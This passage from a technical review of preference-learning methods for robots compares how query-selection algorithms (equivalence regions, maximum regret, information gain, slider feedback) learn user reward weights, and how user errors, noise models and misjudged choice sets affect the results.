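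They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal, based on the claim that no later query can be expected to be more informative than the best one available now. That claim is true if the program fixes its queries in advance, but can be false if it adapts them to the answers. Suppose a user is equally likely to work in the east or west wing of a building, and equally likely to object or not object to a robot in their own corridor. Asking which wing they work in yields 1 bit and costs 1.05. Asking whether they object to a robot in the east corridor yields 0.81 bits, because the chance of a yes is only 1/4, and costs 0.85, and the same is true for the west corridor. Each question costs more than it yields, so the program stops. But if it had asked about the wing first, asking about that wing's corridor would then have yielded a full bit. The two questions together would have yielded 2 bits and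 cost 1.90, so the program should have continued. Boutilier had made the same objection in 2002 to programs that look only one question ahead.

A program that maximises information gain may also ask questions that can't affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot has narrowed t to either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. Route A is best in both cases, so the robot will take it whatever the user says. Comparing A with B would still yield about 0.05 bits, so the program would ask the question if the minimum gain it required were lower than that.

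## Asking only what changes the best behaviour

Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić, Stephen Smith and their colleagues developed methods that avoid questions whose answers can't affect what the robot does. These methods treat two sets of weights as different only if they lead to different behaviour. The later methods also account for how much worse the wrong behaviour would be.

### Rules that a robot may break

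*Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (Wilde and Kulić, 2018) studies the kind of industrial robot described earlier, whose user draws rules on a map, such as speed limits and areas to avoid. Obeying all of them can take a lot of time. In one example, a trip takes 62 seconds if the robot obeys every rule and 46 seconds if it crosses one of the areas to avoid. The user might accept the crossing to save 16 seconds, but would find it hard to say in advance how many seconds each rule is worth.

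The program represents the building as a graph, in which each edge is a short movement with a known travel time. The cost of a path P is

C(P) = T(P) + w₁φ₁(P) + w₂φ₂(P) + …

Here T(P) is the travel time and φᵢ(P) counts the edges on which the path breaks rule i. The hidden weight wᵢ is the number of seconds the robot would have to save to make one such violation worthwhile. Cost is negative reward, so the user wants the path with the lowest cost. Travel time always has a weight of 1, so the answers can reveal the other weights in seconds, not only their proportions.

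This first method assumes that the user always prefers the path with the lower cost, so each comparison gives a linear inequality. In a small example from the paper, the robot has three paths.

| Path | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys both rules | 8 | 8 |
| Breaks rule 1 | 6 | 6 + w₁ |
| Breaks both rules | 4 | 4 + w₁ + w₂ |

Suppose the user prefers breaking both rules to breaking neither, so w₁ + w₂ is at most 4. The user then prefers breaking only rule 1 to breaking both, so w₂ is at least 2. Together, these answers mean that w₁ is at most 2, so the second path has a cost of at most 8. It is therefore the best path, although w₁ could still be anything from 0 to 2 and w₂ anything from 2 to 4.

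### Equivalence regions

Wilde and Kulić call two weight vectors equivalent if their best paths take the same time and break the same rules equally often. An equivalence region is a set of weight vectors that are all equivalent. In the running example, the regions for t are [0, 1/3], where route C is best; [1/3, 2/3], where B is best; and [2/3, 1], where A is best. Each of Regan and Boutilier's nondominated policies has such a region.

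To choose a route, the robot only has to find which region t is in. Suppose it has established that t is at least 0.5. A program that halves the interval next asks whether t is at least 0.75. If the answer is yes, A is best, but if it is no, t is between 0.5 and 0.75, where either A or B could be best. Comparing A with B amounts to asking whether t is at least 2/3, so either answer identifies the best route. For a user with t = 0.7, a program that always halves the interval needs four questions, at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, while comparing A with C and then A with B takes only two.

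With more than one unknown weight, the regions are polytopes. Each region contains the weights for which one path is at least as good as every other, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality. A region is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The program can stop when one path is optimal at every corner of the feasible set, because that path is then optimal for all the remaining weights.

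The program starts with a path that obeys every rule and then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for weights that fit all the answers so far and are not equivalent to any weights it has already tried.
2. It computes the best path for these weights.
3. It asks the user to compare this path with the best one so far, and keeps the one that the user prefers.

The procedure stops when it can't find any new weights. Wilde and Kulić prove that it eventually finds the user's best path, because each choice between two paths eliminates at least the region of the rejected path, and a graph has a finite number of paths. But in the worst case, the number of questions equals the number of paths, which can grow exponentially with the size of the map. The feasible set can also have too many corners to check, so their program checks only some of them.

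They tested two ways of finding new weights on layouts of real industrial facilities, with simulated users who never made a mistake. The first searches from corner to corner of the feasible set, starting from the best weights so far. The second starts with the smallest weights the answers allow, so it begins by proposing a path that saves a lot of time. The second usually found good paths sooner. For a simulated user with 20 rules, many of them unimportant, the final path was over 80% better than the one that obeyed every rule. For a user with a few important rules, the original path was usually already the best.

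When Wilde and Kulić drew the weights at random, the program needed 4 to 12 questions for 5 to 20 rules, and it improved on the original path in 57.4% of trials. The number of questions grew more slowly than the number of rules. Each new path took 22 to 54 seconds to compute on average, so a real user would have to wait between questions.

### A user study with 31 people

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) tried the method with people in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*. The 31 participants, mostly from an engineering faculty, drew an average of 21 rules each for a simulated industrial site with loading docks, storage areas and an assembly line. Each person then compared up to 20 pairs of paths, with the travel times and broken rules displayed beside the map.

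The robot had to make many trips across the site, so the program also had to choose which trip to ask about. For each question, it picked five trips at random, found an alternative path for each, and asked about the trip whose alternative saved the most time. It combined the answers about all trips into one feasible set, so an answer about one trip could change the robot's path on another.

All but one participant accepted at least one alternative that departed from their own rules. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons, and at least once for 62% of the trips they saw. Wilde and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the robot's average travel time by what it would have been without rules. This ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.55, or by about 14%. Differences between users also shrank, with the largest improvements for those whose rules had slowed the robot most.

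The fall in travel time is weaker evidence than it may seem. The program starts every rule at its highest possible weight and lowers the weights only when the user accepts a violation, so almost any accepted alternative makes the robot faster. Travel time also isn't what users want to minimise, since they drew the rules for other reasons. Users' choices are better evidence that they had misjudged the effect of their rules. But the study compared the results only with each person's original rules, so it doesn't show whether other ways of choosing questions would have worked as well.

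Some participants complained that both paths contained something they disliked. Others rejected a path because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, although they would have accepted breaking only the minor one. The program could not determine which violation they objected to.

Four of the 31 participants gave contradictory answers about different trips, so no weights fitted all their answers. The other 27 may also have made mistakes, because a wrong answer doesn't always contradict the rest. A method that permanently removes weights after each answer can't recover from such mistakes.

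### Probabilities for regions

Wilde, Kulić and Smith therefore developed the Bayesian method that they published in 2019. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis, presents a version of it. Instead of a distribution over all possible weights, the program keeps one probability for each equivalence region. The answer model says that the user prefers the better of two paths with a probability p above 1/2. If the user prefers path P to path Q, the program multiplies the probability of each region by

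- p, if P is better than Q for all weights in the region,
- 1 − p, if Q is better for all of them,
- 1/2, if P is better for some and Q for others.

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the three regions in the running example start with equal probabilities and p is 0.85. The user first prefers A to C. These routes are equally good at t = 1/2, which lies inside B's region, so that region gets the factor 1/2. The user then prefers A to B, which counts against the regions of both B and C.

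| Best route | At the start | After "A, not C" | After "A, not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Three probabilities are much easier to handle than a distribution over a continuous range of weights, but the third factor discards some information. With several features, two answers may together rule out a region that neither rules out alone. The program would still give that region some probability, because it would multiply the region's probability by 1/2 after each answer.

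Wilde proves that the program's best estimate converges to the correct region with probability 1. The proof first considers repeated questions about a single pair of paths. If k of n answers are correct, the program assigns the correct answer a probability of

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))ⁿ⁻²ᵏ).

Each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, so three correct answers and two wrong ones give a probability of 0.85, the same as a single correct answer. If the user is right more than half the time, correct answers will outnumber wrong ones by a growing margin in the long run, so the probability approaches 1. This holds even if the program's estimate of p is wrong, as long as the estimate is also above 1/2.

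The proof extends this to many paths only if the questions compare the user's best path with others and bear on every other region infinitely often. It therefore doesn't guarantee how well the program does after 20 questions. To make faster progress, the program greedily chooses each question to remove as much probability as it can from the wrong regions. According to the thesis, this method outperformed volume removal in simulations. Listing all the regions is computationally intractable, so the program works with a sample of paths.

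Another limitation of equivalence regions is that they treat any two different paths as distinct, however similar their costs. A building may have a hundred paths that differ by a second or two and one that blocks a fire exit. A program that tries to eliminate as many regions as possible may use its questions to compare the hundred similar paths. Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, add that in some problems every question affects only a few regions, so learning is slow.

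### Regret as a ratio of costs

Their 2020 method considers how costly a mistake would be. If path P is optimal for weights w, its regret under other weights v is

regret(w,v) = (cost of P under v) / (lowest cost of any path under v).

A regret of 1 means P is also optimal for v, and a regret of 1.5 means it costs 50% more than necessary. Regan and Boutilier instead subtract the value of the chosen policy from the value of the best one. At t = 0, route A costs 8 and route C costs 2, so choosing A has a regret of 4 as a ratio and 6 as a difference.

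Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the difference but not the ratio, which is an advantage of the ratio when the scale of the weights is arbitrary. But the ratio depends on costs that every route shares. If the robot's constant beeping adds 10 to the intrusion of every route, A and C cost 18 and 12 at t = 0. The difference is still 6, while the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. The ratio also makes sense only if costs are positive.

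Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose a policy and to decide when to stop, whereas Wilde and colleagues use it to choose the question. Their program works as follows:

1. It draws a sample of possible weights and computes the best path for each.
2. It calculates the probability of each sampled w from the answers so far, using a fixed accuracy of 0.85.
3. For every pair w and v in the sample, it calculates the score Pr(w)·Pr(v)·(regret(w,v) + regret(v,w)).
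4. It shows the user the best paths for the pair with the highest score and records which one the user prefers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of questions and then returns the path that is optimal for the average weights.

The score is high if both sets of weights are plausible and the best path under each has a high cost under the other. The program shows the user these two paths, and the answer makes one of the two possible mistakes less likely. It doesn't calculate what it would learn from either answer. Because costs are linear in the weights, the path it returns at the end has the lowest expected cost of any path. Unlike a minimax-regret policy, that path has no bound on how much the user could lose.

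Suppose again that t is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, for which the best routes are C, B and A. If the robot takes C when t is 0.8, the cost is 6.8 instead of 3.2, a regret of 6.8/3.2 = 2.125. Taking A when t is 0.2 has the same regret, so the total for comparing A with C is 4.25. The total for A and B, or B and C, is 2.5. The program therefore asks the user to compare A with C first. If a perfectly reliable user prefers A, t is between 0.5 and 1, and C is no longer the best route for any remaining value. The program then asks the user to compare A with B, and the answer identifies the user's best route, whatever t is.

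As written, the score has a flaw similar to the one in volume removal: it can rank comparing a path with itself above comparing two different paths. A path compared with itself has a regret of 1 in each direction, so the total is 2 instead of 0. If t is 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1, comparing A with C scores 0.9·0.1·4.25 = 0.38, while comparing A with itself scores 0.9·0.9·2 = 1.62. A program can avoid this by excluding such pairs or by subtracting 1 from each ratio.

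Finding the pair with the highest regret over all feasible weights, rather than a sample of them, is a non-convex problem. In an appendix on its difficulty, Wilde reduces the subset-sum problem (finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total) to a discrete version of this problem. Xu and Mannor had reached a similar conclusion about the difference in value.

### How maximum regret compared with information gain

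Wilde and colleagues compared their method with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues in three simulated tasks. The first was the driving task with four features, and the second added features such as acceleration and distance travelled. In the third, a mobile robot crossed an environment with 18 areas that the user wanted it to avoid or use, giving 19 weights, including one for time. Each simulated user answered 10 questions. The users followed the softmax model, although the maximum-regret program assumed a fixed accuracy.

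The researchers measured two errors. The weight error depends on the angle between the learned and true weights. The path error is how much more the learned path costs than the best one, as a fraction of the best path's cost. In the two driving tasks, which use rewards instead of costs, they redefined regret as 1 minus the ratio, so that a path compared with itself scores 0.

In the simple driving task, information gain had a lower weight error and a slightly lower path error after the last two questions, though maximum regret had a lower path error between the second question and the eighth. Wilde and colleagues consider the two methods equally good for this task.

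Maximum regret did better in the larger tasks. With the extra driving features, information gain had a lower path error at first but improved little after the sixth question. It ended with a median error of about 0.05 and an upper quartile of 0.2. With maximum regret, the mean and median were close to 0 after eight questions. In the mobile-robot task, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached 0 only after eight questions, and the mean was still about 0.15. Both methods estimated the weights equally poorly in this task, so maximum regret had found good paths without learning the weights well.

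In the driving tasks, the two programs chose from different sets of trajectories. The information-gain program had 500,000 pairs of random trajectories, while the maximum-regret program had 40,000 pairs of trajectories that were each optimal for some weights. This could have favoured maximum regret, but Wilde and colleagues report that using optimal trajectories for information gain made no difference. In the mobile-robot task, random paths worked very badly for information gain, so the researchers gave both programs the same optimal paths.

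The maximum-regret questions also appeared to be easier. In the simple driving task, the simulated users answered correctly with an average probability of 94% under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. The figures were 96% and 92% with the extra features, and 99% for both methods in the mobile-robot task. The softmax model predicts this, because paths with a high regret differ greatly in cost. The simulations don't show that people would find the questions easier, and Wilde and colleagues left a user study to later work.

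They also tested whether a good result in one situation predicts a good result in another. They generated 200 weight estimates for each of 40 simulated users and measured the errors in one driving situation and in five others with a different starting position for the second car. Path error in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original situation, but only 0.28 with weight error. With the extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

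For the mobile robot, however, neither error in one trip predicted the path error in another. Each weight concerned a single area of the map, so a trip through the east wing gave no information about the west wing. The main drawback of asking only what changes the best behaviour is that the unanswered questions may matter as soon as the robot has a different task. Asking about several trips at once, as in the 2019 user study, partly solves this if the designer knows which trips the robot will make.

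### Saying how much better one option is

A comparison doesn't reveal whether the user cares a little or a lot about the difference. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let users move a slider between two trajectories. The middle means that they are equally good, and each end means a strong preference for one of them. For a user who makes no mistakes, the position of the slider is

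ψ = (R(P) − R(Q)) / (α·δ),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily the user moves the slider all the way. With α = 0.5, for instance, a difference half as large as δ is enough.

In the running example, a user with t = 0.8 and α = 1 has a largest difference of 3.6, between A and C. The reward of A is 0.8 higher than that of B, so the user moves the slider to 0.8/3.6 = 0.22 on A's side. If the robot knows that α is 1, it can solve

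(6t − 4) / (12t − 6) = 0.22…

and obtain t = 0.8 from a single answer. An ordinary comparison would reveal only that t is above 2/3. If α is unknown, a second answer about B and C, for which the slider is at 0.78, provides the missing equation. An answer at the end of the scale is less informative because it gives only an inequality.

Wilde and colleagues prove that the largest possible error after a set of slider answers is never greater than after ordinary choices on the same questions. The proof applies only to users who make no mistakes, because it relies on every slider answer ruling out at least as many weights as the corresponding choice. For real users, the model adds normally distributed noise to the slider's position.

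They compared the slider with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal" in a driving simulation with 10 features, using 284 simulated users per method and 20 questions each. The program chose questions by information gain, by maximum regret or at random. This time regret was a difference in reward, as in Regan and Boutilier's work, though the program still weighted it by probability. The slider improved the results for all three methods. The next table shows the results with the slider. Relative reward is the learned trajectory's reward divided by the highest possible reward, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights.

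| Method | Relative reward after 5 questions | Relative reward after 20 | Alignment after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Maximum regret | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Maximum regret found good behaviour fastest but learned the weights no better than random questions. (The paper's text gives slightly different alignments, 0.76 for maximum regret and 0.75 for random questions.) When the noise was low, it was also worse than random questions at predicting users' answers about random pairs of trajectories. Wilde and colleagues explain that a program looking for the best trajectory learns little about which of two mediocre ones the user prefers. Another method would therefore better suit someone who needs a model of the user's preferences as well as a good robot.

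In two subsequent user studies, people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. They could have preferences about the drink, the robot's speed, the height of its movements and its handling of a pan on the stove. Each person answered 10 questions per method and rated the resulting trajectory from 1 to 5. In the first study, 18 people used three methods: the slider with random questions, the slider with questions chosen by information gain, and the three-way choice with random questions. In the second, 14 people used the slider and the three-way choice, both with questions chosen by information gain. Neither study included maximum regret, so these results concern only the slider.

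In both studies, the program predicted people's answers to 10 further slider questions much better after slider answers than after choices. This was still true in a smaller check on the first study's data, in which half the test questions were choices. But people did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly differently. The average ratings were 4.5 for the slider and 4.2 for choices with information gain, and 3.6 and 3.9 with random questions. People also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 in the two studies, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for choices.

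The extra information therefore improved the predictions without clearly improving the robot's behaviour. Wilde and colleagues suggest that 10 questions were enough to find the best trajectory in this task with either kind of answer, and that a harder task might show a difference. They also found that people's slider positions were much noisier than those in their main simulation, so the model of how people use the slider may be inaccurate.

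### Information about differences between policies

The maximum regret method can ask only about complete paths that are optimal for some weights. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction by separating what the program must learn from what it asks. The program keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and looks for policies that could plausibly be optimal. From these it selects the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. It then asks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about this difference.

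The rule of Lindner and colleagues corrects the weakness in Regan and Boutilier's current-solution rule shown by the earlier example of the corridor and the loading bay. If the loading bay's reward gives no information about the corridor's, a question about the loading bay now scores zero instead of 30, so only the corridor is worth asking about.

The program can ask any kind of question for which it has a model of how the user answers. It could ask for the reward in one place, or ask the user to compare two short clips that are not part of any optimal path. Such questions are useful when the policies are long or hard to judge. Lindner and colleagues report that their method performed similarly to or better than earlier ones with significantly fewer questions.

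A program could be certain that route A is better than route B and still learn from asking by how much, even though the answer wouldn't change which of the two is better. Considering only plausibly optimal policies largely prevents such questions. If t is either 0.7 or 0.9, A is the only candidate, so there is no difference to ask about. But if the program finds its candidates by sampling, it may overlook the user's best policy and stop asking too soon, just as a program with an incomplete list of nondominated policies can underestimate regret.

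## What the methods assumed about the oracle

Many of the methods described so far allow for an oracle that makes mistakes. Regan and Boutilier, Weng and Zanuttini, and Wilde and Kulić in their 2018 method treat every answer as exact, but Sadigh and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Wilde and colleagues in their later work give each possible answer a probability. All of these methods assume that the oracle has one fixed reward function and that any mistakes are random and independent of each other.

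The table compares the main methods. One of them, from *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019), follows each comparison with a question about which feature mattered most.

| Method | Who answers | What the oracle must know | Form of answer | Error model | "I don't know" | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | A user, an expert or a server program | Whether one immediate reward is at least a given number | Yes or no | None | Suggested, as a reward within ε of the number | Simulated answers |
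| Sadigh and colleagues (2017) | A person | Which of two trajectories has the higher total reward | One of two | Softmax | No | Simulated answers and people |
| Bıyık and colleagues (2019) | A person | The same | One of two, or "about equal" | Softmax, with a smallest noticeable difference | Only as "about equal" | Simulated answers and people |
| Wilde and Kulić (2018) | The user who drew the rules | Which of two paths has the lower cost | One of two | None | No | Simulated answers, then 31 people |
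| Wilde and colleagues (2020) | A user | The same | One of two | Right with probability 0.85 | No | Simulated answers |
| Wilde and colleagues (2021) | A user | How much better one trajectory is | Position of a slider | Normally distributed noise | Only as the middle of the slider | Simulated answers and people |
| Basu | A car's passenger | Which trajectory is better, and which feature matters most | One of two, then one feature | Softmax for both questions | Yes, for the feature question | Simulated answers and people |

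A user who says that two routes are about equal gives information about the reward, unlike one who doesn't know. Regan and Boutilier treat "I'm not sure" like "about equal", which is reasonable for a manager who has weighed the matter and finds it close. But a manager who has never seen the corridor blocked may be just as unsure when the true reward is far from the number in the question, and the program would then remove the true reward from the feasible set.

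Even a program may not be an exact oracle. The servers in the computing centre rely on simulation, so their answers are estimates too, though longer simulations can presumably improve them.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the user in the running example cares mostly about intrusion, with a true weight of t = 0.2. Routes A, B and C then have penalties of 6.8, 4 and 3.2, so C is best. The robot treats answers as exact and begins by asking the user to compare A with C. The user presses the wrong button and chooses A, so the robot concludes that t is at least 0.5. It then asks the user to compare A with B. The user correctly chooses B, and the robot concludes that t is at most 2/3.

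Route B is best for every t between 0.5 and 2/3, so the robot calculates a minimax regret of zero, stops asking and takes B. The user's real loss is 4 − 3.2 = 0.8.

The calculation is correct, but it starts from a feasible set that doesn't contain the true weight. Asking the user to compare B and C would have exposed the mistake, because the user would have chosen C, which requires t to be at most 1/3 and contradicts the first answer. The robot never asks this because no value of t left in the feasible set would change its route. A program that asks only what it needs to know therefore collects few redundant answers that could reveal an error.

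Bound queries are worse than comparisons at revealing errors. Suppose the same user wrongly says that t is at least 0.5. The robot then asks whether t is at least 0.75 and whether it is at least 0.625, and the user correctly says no both times. The range is now 0.5 to 0.625, and the robot again certifies B. Further questions would never produce a contradiction, because the robot always asks about a number between the current limits, and either answer is consistent with that range. Correct answers would only narrow the range toward 0.5. Comparisons can reveal some errors, as they did for four of the 31 participants in the 2019 study by Wilde and colleagues.

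Small errors do less damage. Suppose the oracle answers a bound query wrongly only when the true reward is within ε of the number in the question. Each true reward is then at most ε outside the program's limits. A policy's occupancy frequencies add up to 1/(1−γ), so changing every reward by at most ε changes the policy's value by at most ε/(1−γ). Regret is the difference between the values of two policies, so the user's loss can exceed the calculated minimax regret by at most

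2ε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.95, this is 40ε. The guarantee therefore still holds if the oracle is slightly imprecise, but not if it occasionally makes a gross mistake. Regan and Boutilier mention that their method might handle noisy answers through constraints that allow for approximate indifference, or through an analysis of how sensitive regret is to the answers. The bound above is a crude example of such an analysis.

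### How errors accumulate

If an oracle is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Regan and Boutilier's program needed about 60 answers for the assistive-technology task and 200 for the computing centre. The same oracle would have a 95% chance of making at least one error in 60 answers. Even an oracle that is right 99% of the time would have an 87% chance of making at least one in 200. An oracle would need to be right about 99.97% of the time to have a 95% chance of answering all 200 questions correctly.

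Not every error changes the result. A user with t = 0.6 should get route B. If this user mistakenly chooses C over A, the robot concludes that t is at most 0.5 and asks about B and C. The user chooses B, and the robot still takes the right route. The percentages above are therefore the chance that the feasible set excludes the true t, which is higher than the chance of a bad policy.

A program can make errors rarer by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is 95% accurate, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the chance of any error in 20 questions falls from 64% to about 14%. But this takes 60 answers instead of 20, and it works only if the errors are independent, which they may not be, because someone who misread a question the first time may misread it again.

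### When a probabilistic method recovers

With a probabilistic method, later answers can make up for a wrong one, but how quickly depends on the answer model. Suppose that t is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the user with t = 0.2 again makes a mistake in the first comparison and then answers correctly. The table shows the probabilities under a model that assumes the user is right 85% of the time, whatever the options are, and under the softmax model.

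| Answers so far | Fixed accuracy: t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | Softmax: t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A, not C" (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| then "B, not A" | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| then "C, not B" | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

With a fixed accuracy, two correct answers are enough to make the true weight the most probable. The softmax model takes longer. A and C differ in cost by 3.6, so under this model a user with t = 0.2 has only a 3% chance of confusing them, and the program treats the mistake as strong evidence against t = 0.2. The user has to choose C over B twice more before t = 0.2 becomes the most probable value, at 53%. The softmax model suits a user who hesitates between similar options but works poorly for one who sometimes presses the wrong button.

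Assuming the wrong noise level can also cause an error that no number of answers will correct. Suppose a user with t = 0.8 follows the softmax model with a rationality coefficient of 0.385, but the program assumes a coefficient of 1. This user chooses A over C only 80% of the time, instead of the 97% that a coefficient of 1 would give. The program treats the inconsistency as evidence of a smaller difference between the routes. After many such comparisons, its estimate of t is about 0.62, so it takes route B, which is worse for this user than A by 0.8. Asking about all three pairs equally often barely changes the estimate, and more answers only reduce the program's uncertainty around the wrong value.

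Sadigh's method partly avoids this because it learns the length of the weight vector, which reflects how consistent the user is. In the fixed-accuracy model, a wrong accuracy matters less because Wilde's convergence proof holds for any assumed accuracy above 1/2. But a wrong value still makes the probabilities misleading before convergence. After three correct answers and two wrong ones about the same pair, a program that assumes an accuracy of 0.99 gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, while one that assumes 0.6 gives it only 60%. A rule that stops at 95% certainty would stop only in the first case.

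Systematic errors are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a user has t = 0.2 but answers as if t were 0.5, perhaps because the screen makes delays look more important than they are. A user with t = 0.5 would give the same answers, so the program can't distinguish the two users by asking more questions of the same kind, and each answer makes it more confident in 0.5.

### Tests with oracle users and noisy users

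Basu ran simulations that separate these cases. In them, a program learns how a passenger wants a car to drive. After each comparison, it asks which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the choice. It uses volume removal to pick each pair of questions from a pool of 7,000. Basu compared this method with ordinary comparisons for 20 different sets of true weights.

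The first simulated users were oracles that never made mistakes, and the program was built on that assumption. With feature questions, the program assigned a much higher probability to the true weights and had lower regret. The learned weights also pointed in a slightly better direction, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.02).

Basu estimated rationality coefficients from a few real people to make the next simulated users realistic. The coefficient for comparisons was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when each comparison came with a feature question. If two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, people with these coefficients would choose the better one 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. The program chose different comparisons in the two conditions, and the ones with feature questions tended to differ in only a few features, which may have made them easier.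 People also said that the feature questions helped them compare. A person's reliability therefore seems to depend on what the program asks, but methods that assign each user a single accuracy treat reliability as a property of the person. The feature questions still improved all four of Basu's measures with simulated users based on these estimates.

Basu then made the users more or less reliable than the program assumed. The method did about as well as ordinary comparisons when feature answers were almost random, and approached the result for oracle users when the answers were nearly perfect. This is encouraging, but Basu varied only the feature answers and kept the comparisons free of errors. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the program is wrong about the noise in the comparisons, as in the example with the coefficient of 0.385.

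Letting users skip a feature question also helped. In a test with one set of true weights, simulated users said "I don't know" when no feature stood out. After 40 rounds, the program assigned a total probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones, compared with 0.6 when users had to answer. When Basu added this behaviour to the program's model of the user, the model became more accurate, but the figure fell to 0.23. Basu suspects that volume removal works badly with this kind of user model.

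Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, they chose the trajectory learned with feature questions 74% of the time. Nobody knew the students' true weights, so the result shows which trajectories they liked better but not how often they had answered correctly.

An earlier study in the same thesis suggests that people can be systematically wrong about themselves. Participants drove in a simulator and later rated several driving styles, including their own, without being told which was theirs. More than 80% preferred the style they believed was theirs. But on each task, between 46% and 67% of participants misidentified their own style, and most preferred a more defensive style than their own. If a program had asked them whether the car should drive as they do, many would have said yes and got a car they didn't like. They could still say which of the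 styles they were shown they preferred, which is a reason to ask for comparisons instead of self-descriptions.

Basu also questions the assumption that the oracle has one fixed reward function. A passenger may want the car to let another driver merge, become annoyed when that driver slows down, and want to overtake the next time. A method that fits a single set of weights would treat this change as noise. Basu's method learns two sets of weights and how a person switches between them, using comparisons that continue from the previous choice. But in the user study, the two sets of weights learned for each person did not differ significantly, so the study provides little evidence that people switched.

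### What people judge when they compare trajectories

An oracle may answer carefully and consistently but judge something other than what the program assumes. Sadigh and colleagues, and most later researchers who learned rewards from comparisons, assumed that people compare trajectories by their total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this assumption against the alternative that people compare trajectories by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour.

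Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and is five steps from its goal. In one short clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a user who compares totals would be indifferent. Most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues capture this with the regret of a clip:

value of the first state − (rewards in the clip + value of the last state).

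Here the value of a state is the total reward the best policy would collect from it. The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them the rewards of a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination without hitting a sheep. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They tested how well models based on total reward and regret predicted these preferences, using a loss that is 0.69 for random guessing and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to a typical probability of 54% and 57% for people's actual answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither came close to predicting individual answers.

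The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With all the preferences, both models led to nearly optimal policies, but with sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected some of the data to help the total-reward model, which performed worse than a random policy without it. But they had taught the participants what the rewards were. People who bring their own preferences may judge trajectories differently, and people who can't recognise good behaviour can't judge how far a trajectory falls short of it.

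This criticism doesn't affect all the early methods equally. The two models make identical predictions if both trajectories start in the same state, have no random outcomes and continue until the task is over. The complete paths of Wilde and Kulić meet these conditions, but driving clips that end while the car is still moving do not. A viewer may reject such a clip because the car is about to crash, even though the total reward up to that moment is high.

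Knox and colleagues also show that a perfectly reliable oracle can be less informative than an unreliable one. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives either a loss of 10 or a gain of unknown size, with equal probability. A user who compares the three outcomes by total reward and never errs will rank the gain first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the gain is 9, which makes the safe action better, or 11, which makes the risky action better. An oracle that follows the softmax model provides more information, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are. A bound query posed as a gamble also solves the problem, since the user must weigh the gain against the loss.

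### What else the oracle could have chosen

An answer shows what a person prefers only relative to the options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

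Suppose a user with t = 0.2 knows only routes A and B and shows the robot route B. If the robot assumes the user chose among all three routes, A, B and C, it infers that t is between 1/3 and 2/3. If it assumes the user chose between B and C, it infers that t is at least 1/3. In both cases the robot infers that the user prefers B to C, when this user would be better off with C.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grid worlds, where the robot had to reach a goal while crossing as little lava as possible. When the person overlooked the best option but the robot considered every option the person considered, the mean regret was 0.228. When the person also had options the robot didn't consider, the mean was 2.059. The median was zero in both cases, so a few disastrous errors account for most of the difference. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume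 a large set of options if it isn't sure which ones the person considered.

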